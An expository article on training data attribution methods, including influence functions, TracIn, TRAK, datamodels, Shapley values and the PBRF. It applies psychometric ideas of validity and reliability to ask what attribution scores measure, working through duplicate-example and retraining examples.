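# Validating data attribution scores as measurements of training influence

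## Attribution scores and the idea of a valid measurement

Training data attribution traces the behaviour of a trained model back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method takes one output of the model and gives each training example an attribution score, a number for how much that example contributed to the output. Researchers use the scores to explain strange answers, to look for mislabelled or poisoned data, and to decide what to train on next. In all of these uses, they assume that the scores measure something. Psychologists and examination boards have worked for most of a century on whether test scores measure something, and they have a well-developed vocabulary for the problem.

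In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training text behind a reply from an AI assistant. A user had proposed a bargain between the assistant's "helpfulness module" and its "harmlessness module", and the assistant called it a terrible idea. The researchers excluded passages whose influence was concentrated in a handful of words. For a language model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the top remaining passage, with a score of 0.126, discussed how to set a cleaning robot's objective so that it does no damage while it experiments. Someone using this score would like to conclude that the passage made the model reply as it did.

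A score of 0.126 on the scale used by Grosse and colleagues means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 0.126, which multiplies its probability by about 1.13. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight outputs whose scores they plotted. Since the replies contain far more information than that, they concluded that the model had learned them from a great many passages together. It is therefore too strong to say that the passage made the model write the reply. That claim also refers to the wrong model, because the assistant that wrote the reply was a larger, fine-tuned system, and the scores are for smaller models that had only been pretrained. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top passage scored 0.681, enough to nearly double the reply's probability, yet that passage is a complaint about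 parody and misinformation whose visible link to the reply is the phrase "race to the bottom". Small models may really learn from shared phrases, or the method may overrate them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

A training example is one item the model is trained on, such as a labelled image or, in this case, a passage of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss is a number that is high when the model predicts badly, and training lowers it by adjusting the parameters in small steps. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A query is an input and a measured output whose dependence on the training data is being studied, such as a test image and the loss on it. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

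*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set of *n* examples and returns *n* real numbers. The paper also points out that two runs on identical data with different seeds can produce models that behave differently, and that by definition no score attached to the data can explain that difference.

### How the methods produce a number

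Influence functions are the oldest of the gradient methods. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. The idea is to give one training example *z* slightly more weight in the training objective, let the parameters settle at their new optimum, and see how the query's output *f* moves. For a very small change in weight, calculus supplies the answer without any retraining:

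$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The formula reads from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss, $\nabla L(z)$, gives the direction in which the extra weight pushes the parameters. The Hessian, $H$, is a matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the parameter change larger in directions where the loss curves little and smaller where it curves sharply. The gradient of the output, $\nabla f$, then converts this parameter change into a change in the output.

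$H$ has as many rows as the model has parameters, so inverting it directly is impractical for a large network. Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and replaces each layer's share of the matrix with a product of two much smaller ones. The meaning of a score's sign also depends on the convention used. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), an early application to language, a positive score means that the model should become less confident in its prediction if the example is removed. When *f* is the loss and the sign is not flipped, a positive score means that the example increases the loss.

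Dropping the Hessian leaves a plain dot product between two gradients, and this simpler quantity has a justification of its own. One step of gradient descent on example *z*, with step size $\eta$, moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$. To a first approximation it therefore changes the loss on the query $z_q$ by $-\eta \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z_q)$. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from *z* also helps on the query. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built the method TracIn by adding up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training:

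$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_q, \theta_t)$$

TracIn is easy to run but has clear weaknesses. It sums over only the saved checkpoints, which can reduce accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. It also inflates the scores of unusual examples with very large gradients, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports from earlier work. Its derivation assumes training on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. The same survey observes that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and divides the actual change in loss among the training examples, whereas the methods before it estimate the effect of changing the training set.

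TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, turns a hard problem into an easy one that statisticians had already solved. It first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. A random projection shrinks those gradients to a manageable length while roughly preserving the dot products between them, and a known formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression does the rest. For a single model the scores are

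$$\tau(z_q) = \phi(z_q)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{\top} Q$$

where $\phi(z_q)$ is the query's projected gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all the training examples, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix holding, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives to its correct label. Examples that the model already classifies with confidence therefore count for little. The middle term does the job that the inverse Hessian does in an influence function. To smooth out the effect of seeds, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and a final step sets the smallest scores to zero.

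All of these methods use the model at only one or a few points in training. A more thorough approach treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates through it, working backwards from the query's output to the weight on each example at each step. This approach doesn't assume that training has converged, and it accounts for the optimiser and for when each example appeared. It also takes a lot of computing resources, because the backward pass needs the intermediate states of the run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. Six checkpoints were enough in the paper's experiments.

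*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It requires a smooth training procedure, meaning one where a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard procedures are not smooth without modification. It also fixes every random choice, so its scores describe one particular model rather than the average model the same procedure would produce. Predicting the effect of removing an example entirely is still an approximation, because it extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in the example's weight.

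The direct way to score training examples is to retrain the model. Leave-one-out retraining trains the model again without one example and records how the query's output changes. To build datamodels, which Park and colleagues use as a kind of oracle, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the query's output from which examples were present. The regression coefficients are the scores, and estimating them well may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages an example's contribution over every possible subset of the others. Calculating it exactly takes $2^n$ training runs for *n* examples, which Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bergson* as infeasible even for tiny datasets.

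The scores that need the least computation measure how closely a training example resembles the query. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, sort twelve methods into four groups by the information they use, and three of the groups measure resemblance. One compares the model's internal states when it reads the example and the query, for instance the final layer's state at the last token. Another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. The third counts shared words, using the formulas that search engines use. All three rely on the assumption that training on texts like the query helps the model with the query more than training on unrelated texts does. This is plausible, but it remains an assumption, because an embedding or word-overlap score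 would be just as high for a document the model was never trained on.

### Validity, with a school test as the example

In educational measurement, validity describes a particular interpretation or use of a score, rather than the general quality of a test as it does in ordinary speech. The same test can therefore support one interpretation but not another. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, take this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that people must validate the inferences they draw from scores.

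Suppose a school gives its new pupils forty arithmetic word problems and puts the top third into an advanced mathematics class. The school wants to measure mathematical reasoning, but it can observe only the pupils' answers. Psychometricians call a quantity that can't be observed directly a construct. The school is relying on the marks to show that a pupil will cope with algebra, but they might be good evidence only that the pupil can multiply.

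Some of the variation in the marks is luck. A pupil sleeps badly, guesses well, or happens to have practised question 12 the night before. Classical test theory writes the observed mark *X* as a true score *T* plus a random error *E*, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in the marks that comes from the true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

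The school cannot observe *T*, but it can test the same pupils twice and correlate the two sets of marks. If the pupils' ability has not changed and the errors are independent and equally large on both days, that correlation estimates the reliability.

The school's interpretation can be wrong even if the test is highly reliable. If the problems are wordy, weak readers will lose marks at every sitting. Repeating the test cannot reveal this systematic error, so the school needs evidence from outside the test.

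One source is a criterion, an independently obtained value that the school already trusts, such as results in an algebra examination a year later. Random error in either the marks or the criterion pulls the correlation between them towards zero, an effect psychometricians call attenuation. The observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the test has a reliability of 0.81 and the algebra examination only 0.49, even a perfect relationship between the true scores would produce a correlation of 0.63. If the school observed a correlation of 0.6 and discarded its test, it would be mistaking random error in the examination for a fault in the test.

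Marks on the word problems should agree with marks on a different kind of mathematics test, such as an oral one. Such agreement is convergent evidence. The marks should agree much less with marks on a reading test, and this lower correlation is discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not mainly reflect some other property. If the two correlations are about equal, the school has reason to think it has been measuring reading. Psychometricians often put both kinds of correlation in a single table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

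Consequential evidence concerns the effects of acting on the marks. Pupils who have only recently learned the language of instruction are placed in the lower class, where they are taught less algebra. They then do worse in the algebra examination, which makes the original placement seem correct. Theorists dispute whether, and how far, such consequences are part of validity.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl coined the term construct validity in 1955, for attributes that no single observation settles. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that Messick later combined the separate kinds of validity into one overall judgement, with six aspects in his 1995 account. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, made this unified view official. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists the five sources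 of evidence now used in that judgement: the content of the test, the processes by which people answer, the internal structure of the responses, relations to other variables, and consequences. No formula combines the five into a grade, so anyone who claims that a measurement is valid has to argue for it from the evidence.

### From a score to a decision

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) and earlier work, the psychometrician Michael Kane gives that argument a workable order by treating the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. After marking, the chain runs from the observed score to the average score over repetitions, then to the quantity people mean when they talk about the score, and finally to a decision. The same chain applies quite directly to attribution scores.

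| Inference | In the school | For an attribution score | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score to repeatable score | A pupil with 31 marks today would get about 31 on another day, with other problems | A passage that scores 0.126 would score about the same with another seed, checkpoint or random projection | Random error |
| Repeatable score to the quantity meant | The marks reflect mathematical reasoning | The score reflects how the output depends on having trained on the passage | Systematic error, such as a score that follows word overlap or gradient size |
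| Quantity meant to a decision | Pupils who reason well belong in the advanced class | An influential example deserves deletion, credit or payment | Missing facts that no measure of influence contains |

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, treat the first of these inferences much as a psychometrician would. They write each of an attribution method's predictions as a stable part plus noise from the method's random choices, and they reduce the noise by averaging over independent repetitions. Their correction for noisy retraining comes from a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman, a founder of test theory.

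Each inference drawn from a score needs its own evidence. A similarity score from a fixed embedding model is repeatable, since the same two texts always yield the same number, but repeatability doesn't show that the score reflects training influence. Even a perfect measure of influence would not settle some decisions. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, warns that scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation. An image could have a large effect on a model's output without the output copying anything from it.

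Computer scientists have borrowed these ideas before. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied construct validity and reliability to the quantities that fairness research tries to measure. Xiao and colleagues evaluated sixteen metrics for machine-written summaries by the standards an examiner would apply to a test. The closest precedent for attribution is *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which examined the measures researchers use to grade explanations that describe a model's internal state in terms of concepts people can recognise. Four of the measures proved too unreliable to keep, including one that relied on a language model to do the grading.

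A high correlation with a poor criterion is weak support for an attribution score. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for language models used as judges of text in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Early papers defended this use by showing that the models' ratings correlate with human ratings, but the human ratings were themselves inconsistent, with vague instructions and shifting definitions of qualities such as fluency.

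### What a laboratory can do and a school cannot

Attribution scores differ from school tests in one important way: they can be checked by experiment. Nobody can remove a pupil's mathematical reasoning, give the same test again and see whether the marks fall, so a school has to rely on correlations to argue that its test is valid. A laboratory can remove an example from a training set, retrain the model and measure what changes. Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times to check the scores of four methods. Attribution therefore has a causal criterion in principle, and a method that fails it cannot be defended on the grounds that what it measures is unobservable.

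Retraining is an imperfect criterion because each run has its own random error. Vary and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of their data and compared the variance due to the random seed with the variance due to the choice of subset. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the median ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 3.43. A single retraining therefore has a reliability of about 0.23, where reliability is the share of the total variance due to the choice of subset. For the language model BERT on a question-answering task, the ratio was 0.19, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.84. A reliability of 0.23 would be unacceptably low for an examination. The usual remedy is to average over many runs, which multiplies the compute required.

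A training example's influence depends on the query and on the other examples in the training set, whereas a pupil's ability to reason mathematically goes with the pupil from one classroom to the next. If the training set holds two copies of a passage, removing one may change almost nothing, because the model still learns from the other. A statement such as "this is a high-influence document" is therefore too incomplete to be true or false unless it specifies the query and the rest of the training set.

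The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues defend a stricter, causal theory of validity, which *From Prompts to Constructs* summarises. On this theory, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. Both conditions are hard for attribution scores to meet. The classical influence function assumes a single best set of parameters that shifts smoothly as an example gains weight. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often have no unique optimum, in which case the response that the formula describes is not well defined. The causal condition is a problem because most methods compute their scores from a training run in which the example was present throughout, so the effect of removing it cannot have produced the score. At most, the score and the effect both follow from the same facts about the model and its data,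 and whether they do has to be tested.

Attribution methods have an underappreciated advantage over school tests. Anyone can read a method's formula, while an examiner can only guess how a pupil reasons through a word problem. Some failures can therefore be found before running any experiment. TracIn is sensitive to large gradients because it uses a dot product, and embedding similarity is defined without reference to whether any training took place.

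Having a causal criterion is mostly no advantage for the largest models. Grosse and colleagues judged that leave-one-out retraining would take too much computation and was, in any case, a poor match for what influence functions approximate. They instead compared their scores with a substitute, the change in a trained model when one example gains weight while the model's parameters and predictions stay close to their original values. EK-FAC tracked this substitute better than a plain gradient dot product did, both on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model. They then computed scores for the 52-billion-parameter model, and they state that they did not examine how well the substitute captures the aspects of training that people ultimately care about. The evidence for the cleaning-robot passage's score of 0.126 is that comparison on smaller models, and no retraining has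 confirmed the score.

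## The different quantities that training influence can mean

Someone with enough money could check the cleaning-robot passage's score of 0.126 with several different experiments. They could retrain the 52-billion-parameter model without the passage, either once with the original seed or many times with new ones. They could train the finished model a little further, with and without the passage. They could also remove the passage together with every other text that makes the same point. Each experiment measures something people call training influence, but their results can differ even if nobody makes a mistake.

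Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a logistic regression classifier trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The model has a single best set of parameters, so they could accurately calculate how it would respond to a change in the data. They then ranked the training examples under several definitions of influence. The rankings differed between deleting an example and giving it extra weight, and between measuring the query's loss and measuring its logit, the raw score for a label before the model converts it to a probability. A ranking based on one gradient step was almost uncorrelated with a ranking based on letting the parameters settle at a new optimum. A method that matches one of these rankings perfectly will fail a test against another, and that failure is not evidence about the quality of its approximations.

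In the formulas below, $f(S,\xi)$ is the model's output on the query after training on the set $S$ with seed $\xi$, and $S \setminus z$ is the training set without example $z$. A positive value means that including $z$ raises the output, although some of the papers use the opposite sign.

### Retraining without the example

The expected leave-one-out effect is the difference between two averages over seeds:

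$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[f(S,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[f(S \setminus z,\xi)]$$

In statistics, this is called an average treatment effect. The units are training runs, like the patients in a drug trial, and the treatment is the presence of *z*. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect is the average difference between them. A doctor can never observe both outcomes in the same patient, which *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), following Paul Holland, describes as the fundamental problem of causal inference. A laboratory can come much closer to observing both, because it can repeat a training run with the same seed but without *z*.

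*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* averages over training examples instead of seeds. It defines the effect of training at a given step for the examples used at that step, and estimates what would have happened without that training from comparable groups of examples. This avoids retraining, but because the result is an average, it describes a typical example from that step and doesn't give the effect for an individual passage.

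To measure the expected effect directly, researchers train *R* models on the full data and *R* models without *z*, then subtract the averages. They can reuse the full-data models for every example, so scoring all *n* examples takes *R*(*n* + 1) training runs. *R* usually has to be large, because removing one example tends to change the output less than changing the seed does. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, limited the computation by using training sets of only 150 and 500 images. For each training set, with and without the example, they trained ten models and used the last five checkpoints of each. They treat the leave-one-out effect as a random variable with a mean and a variance, because the difference between one model from each group depends on which models are drawn.

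The average is the right quantity for someone choosing data for a future model, because they don't know or don't care which seed they will get and want to know what the training procedure tends to produce. The definition assumes that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines systems for which this is false, because what the model learns affects the data it collects next. In these systems, removing an early example changes later ones, and the effect of the removal has to include the effect of that change.

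Someone investigating a model that already exists has a different question. They want to know what the example did to this model, and the average over models that nobody trained may be a poor guide. The corresponding quantity fixes every random choice at the value it had in the original run, $\xi_0$:

$$f(S,\xi_0) - f(S \setminus z,\xi_0)$$

Ilyas and Engstrom call predicting a model's output when the training seed is fixed "single-model" attribution. They motivate it by splitting the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. A better method can reduce the first part, the squared gap between the prediction and the average output over seeds, but no method can reduce the second, the variance of the output across seeds. Fixing the seed makes this variance zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible in principle.

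If the training run is exactly reproducible, the experiment takes *n* + 1 runs, the original and one retraining per example. Removing an example must not change the random choices. If every later example moved up one place in the training order, the comparison would combine the effect of the removal with that of the reordering. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by leaving the example in place and setting its weight in the loss to zero.

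Comparing the actual model with the average of new models trained without an example mixes the example's effect with chance variation in the original run. If that run happened to give an unusually high output, every training example would seem to have raised it, including examples with no effect. Nguyen and colleagues mention this approach, which treats the trained model as fixed, but do not adopt it.

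The single-run effect may not reflect what the model learned from an example, because a small disturbance early in training can send a run to a different solution whatever the example contains. Suppose that removing *z* changes the output by +0.30, −0.20, +0.25 and −0.15 in four runs with different seeds, an average of +0.05. The effect on the first model really was +0.30, but it is less clear that the model learned that much from *z*. This sensitivity is one reason Ilyas and Engstrom restrict their method to smooth training procedures. Averaging exact single-run effects over many seeds gives the expected effect, so a method that predicts single-run effects well can also estimate the expected effect if it is repeated for each seed.

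### Changes in more than the average

A training example can greatly affect how much a model's output varies between training runs without changing the average output. Suppose four runs with the example give outputs of 4, 5, 5 and 6, and four runs without it give 1, 3, 7 and 9. Both averages are 5, so the expected leave-one-out effect is zero. But a single model trained without the example may give an output far from 5.

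Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence so that it can cover such cases. Let $\mu_S$ be the probability distribution of the query's output over training runs on $S$. The distributional influence of *z* is

$$\Delta(\mu_S \,\|\, \mu_{S \setminus z})$$

where $\Delta$ is some measure of how two distributions differ. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means, this is the expected leave-one-out effect again. If it is the increase in variance on removal, the influence in the example above is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The third option they consider is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single number it is easy to calculate. Sort the outputs of both sets of runs, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and take the root mean square of the differences.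 Here the differences are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the distance is about 2.55.

The choice of $\Delta$ can change which example ranks first. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks on a regression task with one input and one output, and looked at the predictions for a chosen test input. The most influential training point was $x_{30}$ by mean shift and $x_{31}$ by Wasserstein shift. Removing $x_{31}$ moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A researcher who ranked the points by mean shift would have little reason to keep $x_{31}$, and without it the next model's prediction would depend heavily on its seed.

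They also tried the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used influence functions to pick examples whose removal should change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Finding such examples could help a developer who wants repeated training runs to give consistent results.

The experiment is the same as for the expected effect, but it needs more seeds because the spread of a distribution is harder to estimate than its mean. The Wasserstein distance is never negative, so it does not show whether the example raised or lowered the output. Two finite sets of runs from the same distribution will also almost always be some distance apart, so a measured distance means little until it is compared with the distance between two sets of runs on identical data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the linear datamodeling score, a common test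 that compares predicted outputs with those of models retrained on random subsets, uses only the averages. Detecting an example like $x_{31}$ therefore does not improve a method's score on that test.

### Two copies of one example

All the quantities so far compare the full training set with the same set minus one example. This can give odd results when the data contain duplicates, even if there are only two examples.

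Let A and B be identical training examples. The model's output on the query is 1 if it trained on at least one of them and 0 if it trained on neither, whatever the seed. If $F$ is this output, then $F(\varnothing) = 0$ and $F(A) = F(B) = F(A,B) = 1$.

Suppose the output $F$ is 1 when the training set contains A, B or both, and 0 when it contains neither. The leave-one-out effect of A is $F(A,B) - F(B) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and by symmetry B's is also 0. Removing both gives $F(A,B) - F(\varnothing) = 1$, so the pair is responsible for the entire output even though each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Fixing the random seed or comparing whole output distributions gives the same result, because the output does not vary between training runs.

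*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) describes this sensitivity to similar examples as a weakness in the reliability of leave-one-out scores. It is not a reliability problem in the psychometric sense, because repeating the experiment would give 0 each time. A score of 0 is correct as the effect of deleting one copy of a duplicated text, but wrong as a measure of whether the model learned from that text.

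The Shapley value handles the duplicates by averaging over smaller training sets as well. It gives example *z* the value

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus z} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(T \cup z) - F(T)\big]$$

The weights come from adding the examples to the training set one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in output when it is added. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. With two examples, A and B, there are two orders. If A is added first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and A gets 1. If B is added first, the output is already 1 when A is added, so A gets 0. A's Shapley value is therefore 1/2, and so is B's. The two values sum to the full group effect of 1.

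The same argument applies to any number of copies. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) derives this for data in groups of interchangeable points, where one point is enough to cover its group. In a group of two or more points, each has a leave-one-out value of exactly 0. The Shapley value divides the group's worth equally, so each of *m* copies gets 1/*m* of it. Each copy of a passage that appears a thousand times on the web would therefore have a tiny score by either measure, even if the model's answer depended entirely on that passage.

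Datamodels also average over subsets, but the researcher chooses how large the subsets are. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used random subsets containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and their regression takes the form

$$F(T) \approx w_0 + \sum_{z \in T} w_z$$

The weight $w_z$ is the score of example *z*. When each model is trained on a random half of the data, ordinary least-squares weights provably approach, up to scale and as the number of models grows, the difference in average output between models trained with *z* and models trained without it. This difference is also an average treatment effect, but it measures the effect of including *z* in random subsets of the training set instead of in the full set. In practice, the weights were fitted with a version of regression that pushes small weights to zero.

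Suppose each of the duplicates, A and B, is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. When A is present, the output is 1. When A is absent, the output is 1 only if B is present, so it averages *p*. The weight of A is the difference, 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.5 this equals the Shapley value, and with *p* = 0.9 it falls to 0.1, because B is nearly always present when A is absent.

| Quantity | Copy A | Copy B | Sum of the two |
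|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Datamodel weight, each copy present 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Datamodel weight, each copy present 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effect of adding the copy to an empty training set | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The true effect of removing the pair is 1, so adding up individual scores can give too little or too much. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) criticizes methods that score a group by summing its members' scores for over-counting near-duplicates, among other faults. No choice of scores fixes this completely. Even with *p* = 0.5, where the two weights correctly add up to 1, the best linear fit has an intercept of 0.25 and predicts 1.25 for the training set with both copies, 0.75 with one copy and 0.25 with neither. It is wrong by 0.25 in every case, because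 a sum cannot represent an effect that is the same with one copy as with both.

Ilyas and colleagues report the same effect in real data, using the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, nearly every subset contains plenty of similar photographs, so the output hardly varies and no single image gets much weight, although their combined effect may be large. With a smaller $\alpha$, some subsets lack most of these photographs, and the regression can then divide their combined effect among them. But a small $\alpha$ works badly for an unusual photograph that the model gets right because of two or three training images, since those images are missing from most subsets and the regression spreads their effect over many others. Because no setting is neutral, a datamodel score is incomplete unless its $\alpha$ is reported.

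The calculation needs many models, though each one contributes to the score of every training example for every query. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on halves of CIFAR-10 and 1.5 million on tenths of it. Each half-data model took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 a day and all 300,000 in about a week. Exact Shapley values would require $2^n$ training runs, which is infeasible for a dataset of this size.

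Subset averages suit people who want to divide credit, but those people disagree about how to credit duplicates. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) prefers the Shapley value for two copyright owners with nearly identical data, because leave-one-out can leave both with almost nothing. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that a firm could copy someone else's dataset, add nothing, and collect half the payment. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the two-player calculation to a pair of interchangeable AI models and counts the value of 1/2 as a defect, because it hides that one model is redundant. The three papers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about who ought to be paid, or which model is worth keeping, and retraining experiments could not settle those questions.

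### Starting from the finished model

Many people who want attributions cannot retrain the model from scratch, perhaps because its training code is private or the original run cost too much to repeat. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish having only the final model from also having the training algorithm or checkpoints from the run. They argue that someone with only the final model cannot find out what an example contributed to it, but can still measure how sensitive the model is to that example now.

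Their proposed standard is to train the model further, with and without the example. Let $\theta_f$ be the final parameters and $\Delta\theta(S,\xi)$ the change produced by further training on $S$ with seed $\xi$. With $f$ now written as a function of the parameters, the sensitivity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta_f + \Delta\theta(S,\xi)) - f(\theta_f + \Delta\theta(S \setminus z,\xi))\big]$$

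The further training run on the full set is a control. Most networks stop training before they reach an optimum, so further training would change the output even with no examples removed, and subtracting the control corrects for this. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of the order in which the examples appear. Scoring *n* examples with *R* seeds takes *R*(*n* + 1) further training runs, each of which can be much shorter than the original run. The researcher still needs the training data, which model publishers often don't release.

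A document's sensitivity and contribution can differ. Suppose a model learned a fact from one document early on and now predicts the document almost perfectly. The document's gradient is close to zero, so including it in a short period of further training makes almost no difference, and the measured sensitivity will be small. But retraining from scratch without the document might remove the fact altogether. Longer further training without it would give the model time to forget, so the definition of sensitivity has to specify the length of that training. Wei and colleagues found that simple gradient products approximated the effects of short periods of further training well in some cases and became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the gradient products at their best.

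The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, also starts from the finished model. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, introduced it, and it is the substitute for retraining that Grosse and colleagues used for their language models. Instead of subtracting a control run, it changes the training objective so that the finished model is already at the optimum. Write $\theta_s$ for the finished parameters, $h(\theta,x)$ for the network's prediction on input *x*, and $\ell$ for the loss. Removing *z* then gives the parameters

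$$\theta_{-z} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta_s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

and the influence of *z* on the query is $f(\theta_s) - f(\theta_{-z})$.

The sum penalises any change in the model's predictions on its training data. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new prediction minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old one. For squared error, the true label cancels out and leaves half the squared distance between the two predictions, so the model is in effect training on its own earlier predictions. The middle term rewards a higher loss on *z*, which pushes the model to unlearn it. The last term keeps the parameters close to their starting values $\theta_s$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Without the middle term, the minimum is $\theta_s$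 itself.

In their experiments, Bae and colleagues found $\theta_{-z}$ by starting from the finished parameters and training for half as many passes through the data as the original run. Doing this for each of *n* examples would take about as much compute as *n*/2 full training runs. The PBRF is the right quantity for someone who wants to know how a particular trained model would change if it had to do worse on one example while otherwise behaving as before. A developer who must make a released model forget a document, and cannot afford to train a new one, faces a similar problem.

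### Whether the PBRF is a fair criterion

Bae and colleagues compared influence functions with both retraining and the PBRF on five small networks trained on MNIST. The estimates matched retraining poorly, but their linear (Pearson) correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The rank correlations varied more, at 0.99 for two networks, about 0.77 for two others and 0.52 for the fifth. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

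A reader might suspect that the PBRF was chosen because influence functions predict it well, after they failed to predict the original target. Its features do correspond closely to the steps of the influence-function calculation. The calculation is local to the final parameters, so the PBRF starts from them. It adds a constant called damping to the curvature matrix to make it invertible, and the same constant appears in the PBRF as $\lambda$. The calculation also uses parameters that have not converged, and the PBRF's divergence term makes those parameters optimal. The only remaining differences are the linear approximation and the error in solving for the inverse. A high correlation with the PBRF is evidence that these two errors are small, but it doesn't show whether the PBRF matters to anyone.

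The damping constant $\lambda$ makes the problem worse, because the criterion should be independent of the attribution method being validated, and $\lambda$ is one of that method's settings. As $\lambda$ grows, the proximity term dominates, the parameters move only in the direction of the example's own gradient, and the ranking approaches that of a dot product between gradients. Two laboratories that choose different values of $\lambda$ therefore have different criteria for the same model and data.

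Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF on the grounds that developers need a well-defined target to improve an algorithm. Before the PBRF, researchers often judged influence functions by whether they could find mislabelled or poisoned examples. If a new way of inverting the curvature matrix did badly on such a test, nobody could tell whether the inversion was inaccurate or whether an accurate answer didn't help with the task. The PBRF lets researchers distinguish these explanations. Bae and colleagues also argue that retraining is not always the better standard. When training was stopped early, retraining without an example may change the model mainly because it trains for longer, which has little to do with the example.

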